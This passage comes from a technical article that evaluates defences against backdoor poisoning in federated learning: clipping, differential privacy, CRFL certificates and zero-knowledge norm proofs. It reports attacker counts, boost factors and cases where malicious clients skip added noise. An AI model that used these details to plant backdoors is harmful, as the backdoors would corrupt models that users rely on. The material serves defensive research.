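Bagdasaryan and colleagues rejected a median-based bound, saying it greatly reduced accuracy. But their figures are for a different method, in which the server took the median of the clients' values for each parameter instead of the average. With that method, their word-prediction model reached 16.2% accuracy instead of 19.3%. Clipping at 1.5 times the median norm still averages the updates and changes far fewer of them, so this result is weak evidence against clipping.

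### Clipping with 1,000 clients per round

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test with 1,000 clients per round, the attack worked despite clipping and noise when at least 5% of those clients were malicious. Lower clipping bounds and stronger noise stopped it but also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did. With a bound of 15, backdoor accuracy was still 25% at a noise level of 0.1.

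This looks much worse for the defence than the results of Sun and colleagues, who largely stopped the attack with almost no loss of performance. The number of attackers explains much of the difference. If the server applied the full average, 50 attackers with a bound of 15 could together move the model by 50 · 15/1,000 = 0.75 in one round, compared with 0.1 for the single attacker in the earlier test. One attacker among these 1,000 clients could move it by only 0.015.

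Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider 5% realistic because federated learning is meant to work with untrusted devices. However, to have 50 malicious clients in an average round, an attacker would need to control 5% of all clients. This is 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues think a model poisoner could control in a large deployment.

### Why a little noise does not protect privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. For a randomised training procedure A, two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's contribution, and any set of results S, it requires

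P[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. The number ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values give more privacy. At ε = 0.1, one contribution can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from δ. At ε = 3, the factor is 20, and at ε = 8 it is about 3,000.

Weak differential privacy fails to give a useful guarantee partly because the privacy budget accumulates over rounds. Naseri and colleagues point out that a server that uses a budget of ε in each of r rounds uses up to r · ε in total. Even at ε = 1 per round, the total after 300 rounds would be 300, and a guarantee that allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e^300 rules out practically nothing. More careful accounting gives lower totals, but the server must still add enough noise in each round.

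The noise in the handwriting test was far too small to hide a client's participation from someone who knew the other updates. With 24 clients and a bound of 5, one client could change the average by up to 5/24, or about 0.21. If each update received noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, the noise in the average had a standard deviation of about 0.005, or about a fortieth of that change. (If 0.025 was the variance, the noise was about a sixth of that change.) The server also receives the updates unencrypted, so clipping them and adding noise afterward hides nothing from it.

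### Full differential privacy as a defence

Naseri and colleagues tested two stronger versions. In central differential privacy, the server clips the updates, adds enough noise to their average to hide any one client's participation, and tracks the privacy budget. In local differential privacy, each client clips the gradient of each training example and adds noise as it trains. Their local version protects single records within a client's data, so the same ε does not mean the same protection in both versions.

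Differential privacy should also limit backdoors, because if the model would be almost the same without any one client, a single attacker can have little effect on it. This guarantee weakens as the number of attackers grows.

The table gives backdoor accuracy followed by main-task accuracy for runs with one attacker in every round. The Reddit backdoor accuracies are averages over the three trigger sentences.

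| Dataset | No defence | Weak | Local | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 88%, 92% | 16%, about 90% | 10%, 62% (ε = 3) | 6%, 78% (ε = 3) |
| CIFAR-10 | 90%, 84% | 14%, not stated | 10%, 67% (ε = 2.5) | 8%, 78% (ε = 2.8) |
| Reddit | 81%, not stated | 57%, 17% | 48%, 15% (ε = 1.7) | 43%, 16% (ε = 1.2) |
| Sentiment140 | 95%, 80% | 35%, not stated | 20%, 58% (ε = 1.9) | 15%, 55% (ε = 2.2) |

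(The paper also gives 69% for the main-task accuracy of local differential privacy on EMNIST.)

Full differential privacy lowered backdoor accuracy further than weak differential privacy on every dataset, but it often greatly reduced main-task accuracy too. Accuracy on the tweets was 55%, barely better than guessing at random between positive and negative. Larger privacy budgets preserved more main-task accuracy but gave much less protection. With central differential privacy at ε = 8, backdoor accuracy on EMNIST was 38% and main-task accuracy was 83%.

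Naseri and colleagues conclude that local and central differential privacy both defend better than norm bounding. On EMNIST, that conclusion depends on comparing them with a norm bound of 5. A bound of 3 reduced backdoor accuracy to 7%, almost as low as under central differential privacy, and left main-task accuracy at about 90% rather than central differential privacy's 78%. On this task, an operator who wants to stop backdoors and doesn't need a privacy guarantee would do better with the bound of 3.

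Differential privacy helps hide whether a particular image was in the training data, which norm bounding cannot do. In a separate test with four participants, an attacker trying to work this out was right 75% of the time without differential privacy, 55% with local differential privacy and 52% with central differential privacy. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Local differential privacy is also weak because attackers can leave out the noise on clients they control. When only the honest clients added noise, backdoor accuracy was higher than with no defence. With 30 attackers among 100 clients on EMNIST, main-task accuracy also fell from about 96% to 76%. The noise probably weakened honest training but left the attackers' updates at full strength. Attackers cannot opt out of central differential privacy because the server applies it. With ten attackers among 100 clients, it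 reduced backdoor accuracy from 67% to 20% and main-task accuracy from 98% to 82%.

### A guarantee for small triggers

An experiment can show that a defence stopped one attack, but a better attack might still succeed. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence with a mathematical guarantee. For each test input, the defence gives a radius, and if the attacker's trigger is smaller than that radius, the model makes the same prediction as it would have without the attack.

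1. In each round, the server averages the updates as usual. It then clips the whole shared model, instead of the individual updates, and adds Gaussian noise to the parameters.
2. After the last round, the server clips the model again and makes 1,000 copies with different random noise.
3. The copies vote on each test input. A larger lead for the winning label gives a larger radius.

If all R attackers behave alike, the radius in the paper's experiments is approximately

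radius = σ · V / (R · L · a · b · s · λ · q)

where

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise during training;
- V is √(−½ ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)), with p₁ and p₂ the vote shares of the top two labels;
- L measures how strongly a change in a training input can affect the gradient;
- a is each attacker's weight in the average, and b its boost factor;
- s is its number of local training steps, λ its learning rate and q the share of its examples that it poisons.

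The full formula has another factor for the honest rounds after the attack. In principle, enough of these rounds could make the radius as large as desired, but in the experiments the noise was so small compared with the clipping limit that the factor was practically 1.

For handwritten digits, the paper's standard settings have 20 clients, including one attacker that boosts its update by a factor of 10 and poisons 5% of its examples. If the top two labels get 70% and 10% of the votes, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3, while the trigger in the experiments had a size of only 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, and turning a three-by-three black square white is a change of size 3. The guarantee would cover the single pixel but not the square. With the full boost factor of 20, the radius would halve to 0.64, which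 is too small to cover even the single pixel. Adding more noise would increase the radius but reduce accuracy.

The guarantee also depends on restrictive assumptions. The loss must be convex, which excludes ordinary neural networks, and Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression. The theorem assumes that all attackers act once, in the same round, and train honestly afterwards. It also assumes that they train on poisoned data and boost the resulting update, so it does not cover arbitrary updates. To calculate the radius, the server has to assume values for the number of attackers and their boost factor.

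The calculated radii include only the change to the image, as if its label stayed the same. A backdoor attacker also changes the label, because the model would not learn to misclassify images with the trigger if they kept their true labels. The published radii therefore overstate how well the method protects against a real backdoor. Xie and colleagues say the theory could include changed labels, repeated attacks and rare inputs, but they do not calculate radii for these cases in their experiments.

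### Limiting updates that the server cannot see

CRFL clips only the combined model, so it could work without access to individual updates. A norm bound on each client's update is harder to combine with secure aggregation. The random masks that hide each update also hide its norm, and they would no longer cancel in the sum if the server shrank one of the masked updates. Relying on clients to clip their own updates is not enough, because a malicious client will not do it. *ByzSFL* (2025) lists norm bounding among the checks that encryption complicates, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this kind of secure anomaly detection a difficult open problem.

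Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way around this, because they let a client convince the server that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Each client clips its own update and proves that the clipped update is within the bound, and the server rejects clients whose proofs fail.

Lycklama and colleagues built a system of this kind, called RoFL, for a single server. It works as follows:

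1. The client rounds each entry of its update to a small integer, for example of 8 or 16 bits, because the cryptography works with integers.
2. For each integer w, the client sends a commitment, which hides w but prevents the client from changing it later. The commitment is the pair (g^w · h^r, g^r), where g and h are public and r is a secret random mask.
3. The server multiplies the clients' commitments, which adds their exponents and gives g^(Σw) · h^(Σr). The secure aggregation protocol reveals the sum of the masks, Σr, but no individual mask. The server uses it to remove the second part and then recovers Σw, which is feasible because the sum is a fairly small number.
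4. The server multiplies the second halves of the pairs to get g^(Σr) and checks this against the sum it received. If they do not match, a client has used inconsistent masks, and the server abandons the round.
5. The client sends range proofs, which show that its committed integers lie within a permitted range. The server checks them without learning the integers.

Range proofs on all entries are enough to enforce an L∞ bound, which limits the largest single entry. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a proof system that combines these proofs into a very short one. But an L∞ bound is a poor substitute for an L2 bound. If each of 262,144 parameters may change by up to 0.01, the update's L2 norm can reach 5.12, yet an honest update with one entry of 0.02 would fail the check.

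For an L2 bound, the client also commits to the square of each entry, proves that the squares are correct, and proves that their sum is below M². The client still needs a range proof for each entry to exclude large values, because the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number and could make a large sum look small. If it wrapped around at 101, for example, the squares of the update (10, 1) would add up to 101, which would count as 0 and pass any bound.

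### What the proofs cost

For 262,000 parameters, creating the L2 proof took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 seconds on a weaker one. Each client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times as much as without encryption, and the server needed about 20 seconds per client to check the proofs. The L∞ version took about as long but needed only 51 MB.

Lycklama and colleagues reduced this overhead in two ways. The first is for the L∞ bound: the server picks a random sample of entries after the clients have committed to their updates, and clients prove the range only for that sample. If at least 0.5% of a malicious update's entries are too large, a random check of about 3,700 entries has a one in 100 million chance of missing the violation. For 262,000 parameters, this reduced the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds. An attacker who changes only a few entries could escape this check. Sampling does not work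 for the L2 bound, because a single unchecked entry could make the sum wrap around.

The experiments with the L2 bound used a model with fewer trainable parameters, which reduces the number of proofs but also lowers the model's accuracy. The table shows the time per round with 48 clients.

| Model | Secure aggregation only | L2 proofs | L2 with compression | L∞ with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
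| Digits, 19,000 parameters | 2 s | 131 s | 26 s | 20 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,000 parameters | 2 s | 280 s | 53 s | 38 s |
| CIFAR-10, 273,000 parameters | 21 s | 2,250 s (estimated) | 208 s | 131 s |
| Shakespeare text, 818,000 parameters | 881 s | 5,623 s (estimated) | not tested | 1,114 s |

On the larger CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 86% with secure aggregation alone, 85% with L2 proofs and 82% with compression. The sampled proofs added relatively little time on the text model because it already took a long time to train.

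The server can also start the next round while it checks the previous round's proofs, and go back if a check fails. This sped up training by 39% on the larger CIFAR-10 model and 18% on the text model.

### Cheaper and more robust systems

Two servers that do not share information can check norms with much less overhead. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which each client splits every entry into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each server. To check that the sum of squares has not wrapped around, the servers add and subtract random selections of the entries. The results are likely to be small if the update is short and large if wraparound has occurred, so a few such tests replace the range proofs on individual entries.

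For a million parameters, the norm check added 0.49% to the 8 MB that the method would otherwise need, while earlier methods added more than 1,500%. The difficulty is organisational. Lycklama and colleagues report that companies have struggled to set up two independent servers, even with a non-profit running one of them.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) keeps the single server and addresses another weakness of RoFL, which is that a malicious client can force the server to abandon a round. Armadillo identifies such clients and removes their updates from the sum. An earlier system, ACORN-robust, also does this, but it needs 9 to 13 exchanges between clients and server in most of the cases the paper calculates, while Armadillo needs three. Fewer exchanges help when the clients are phones, because some respond too late in each exchange. In simulations, Armadillo took as little as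 about a ninth of the time ACORN-robust did.

For a model with about 16,000 parameters, each Armadillo client took about 15 seconds to produce its proofs and uploaded 660 KB, and the server needed about 15 milliseconds for each additional client. Per parameter, the upload is about a seventh of RoFL's and the server does far less work, but the client's proofs are not faster. The two teams used different machines. The tested settings allow each entry in an update only 13 values, from −6 to 6, and Ma and colleagues exclude very large models such as language models. Their privacy proof assumes the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn what it can from the messages.

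Norm bounds suit this kind of proof because each client needs only its own update to produce it. Krum and the median require comparisons between clients' updates, which take a lot of computation to do cryptographically because even the outcome of a comparison can reveal private information. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler filter that excludes updates pointing in an unusual direction. The server proves to outsiders that it applied the filter correctly, and it produced these proofs within minutes at the scale tested. However, the server sees every update in full, and Lesaignoux and colleagues considered hiding the updates as well to be beyond the scope of a single article.
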